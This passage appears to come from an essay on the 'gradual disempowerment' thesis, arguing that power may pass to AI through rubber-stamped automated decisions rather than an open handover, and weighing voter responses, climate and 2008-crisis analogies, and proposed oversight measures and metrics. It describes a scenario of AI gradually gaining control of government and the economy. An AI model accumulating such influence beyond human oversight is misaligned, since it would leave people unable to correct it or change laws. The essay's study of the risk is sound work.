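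Much of government consists of tasks, such as deciding benefit claims. Suppose an official has to review 500 benefit decisions a day that an AI has drafted. In an eight-hour day she has less than a minute for each, so she will approve nearly all of them. The law still treats her as the person who decides, and no legislature has voted to let AI govern. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, power is more likely to pass to AI through arrangements like this than through an open decision to hand it over.

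### Can voters and legislatures respond?

People can have political influence without working. Most retired people have no job and receive more from the state than they pay in tax, but politicians court them because they vote. Legislatures have also taken power from employers and landowners before, often by extending the vote to people without property. If people dislike what AI does to their jobs or public services, they can elect a government that requires human decisions, taxes automated businesses or gives everyone a share in them.

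Retired people are an imperfect model, however, for a society in which nobody's work is needed. They live among workers who are their children and who expect to retire one day, and the soldiers and officials who would have to enforce the cancellation of an election have parents of their own. If nobody's work were needed, people could not defend the vote by withholding their work. The vote might well survive for a long time anyway, because habits and constitutions persist after the conditions that produced them have gone.

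The scenario also requires a great deal of technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. If progress stopped while AI still depended on many human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power. Voters might also slow AI development.

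Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still change course, and they suggest human oversight of critical decisions, limits on the assets AI systems can own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. But they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get round it, and a country that gives up the benefits of automation may fall behind one that doesn't. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. This may be too pessimistic, since countries have kept expensive rules against child labour and pollution despite foreign competition, although those countries still needed healthy workers.

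### Climate change and financial crises

Lawful conduct has caused enormous harm before. Driving to work is legal, but billions of such choices have warmed the planet. In 2015 a Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the German energy company RWE over a glacial lake that threatened his town. He asked RWE to pay about 0.5% of the cost of flood protection, matching its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. A German appeals court dismissed his claim in May 2025 because the risk to his house was too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe a share of such costs. Courts can therefore divide responsibility for a harm with many causes, at least if scientists can measure each contribution.

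The 2008 financial crisis also grew largely out of lawful decisions. Lenders offered risky mortgages, banks bundled them into securities, and investors bought the securities because rating agencies had judged them safe. Some participants committed fraud, but by the usual count only one Wall Street executive went to an American prison over the crisis. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring large banks to hold more capital and pass regular stress tests.

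Harms with no wrongdoer are therefore not new, and harm-based law dealt with them badly long before AI. Governments relied mostly on advance regulation, which they could pass because the harms left their political systems intact. Climate change does not take away anyone's vote, and the 2008 financial crisis did not give bankers control of Congress, though banks and oil companies both lobbied hard against new rules.

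Gradual disempowerment would damage the public's ability to get laws changed. When a risk only strains existing law, ordinary legal changes can fix the problem, but they require legislators who have some reason to act on the public's behalf. If AI removed that reason, people could know exactly which law they needed and still be unable to get it passed. To that extent the risk is new, although its early stages only strain existing law, because voters can still insist that humans make the decisions that matter most.

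Timing therefore matters, but people's loss of influence is hard to see. Nobody has a measure of it comparable to the continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, or a sign as clear as a failing bank running out of money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and its role in drafting laws. Economic growth would be a misleading guide because it could be highest when people's influence was falling fastest.
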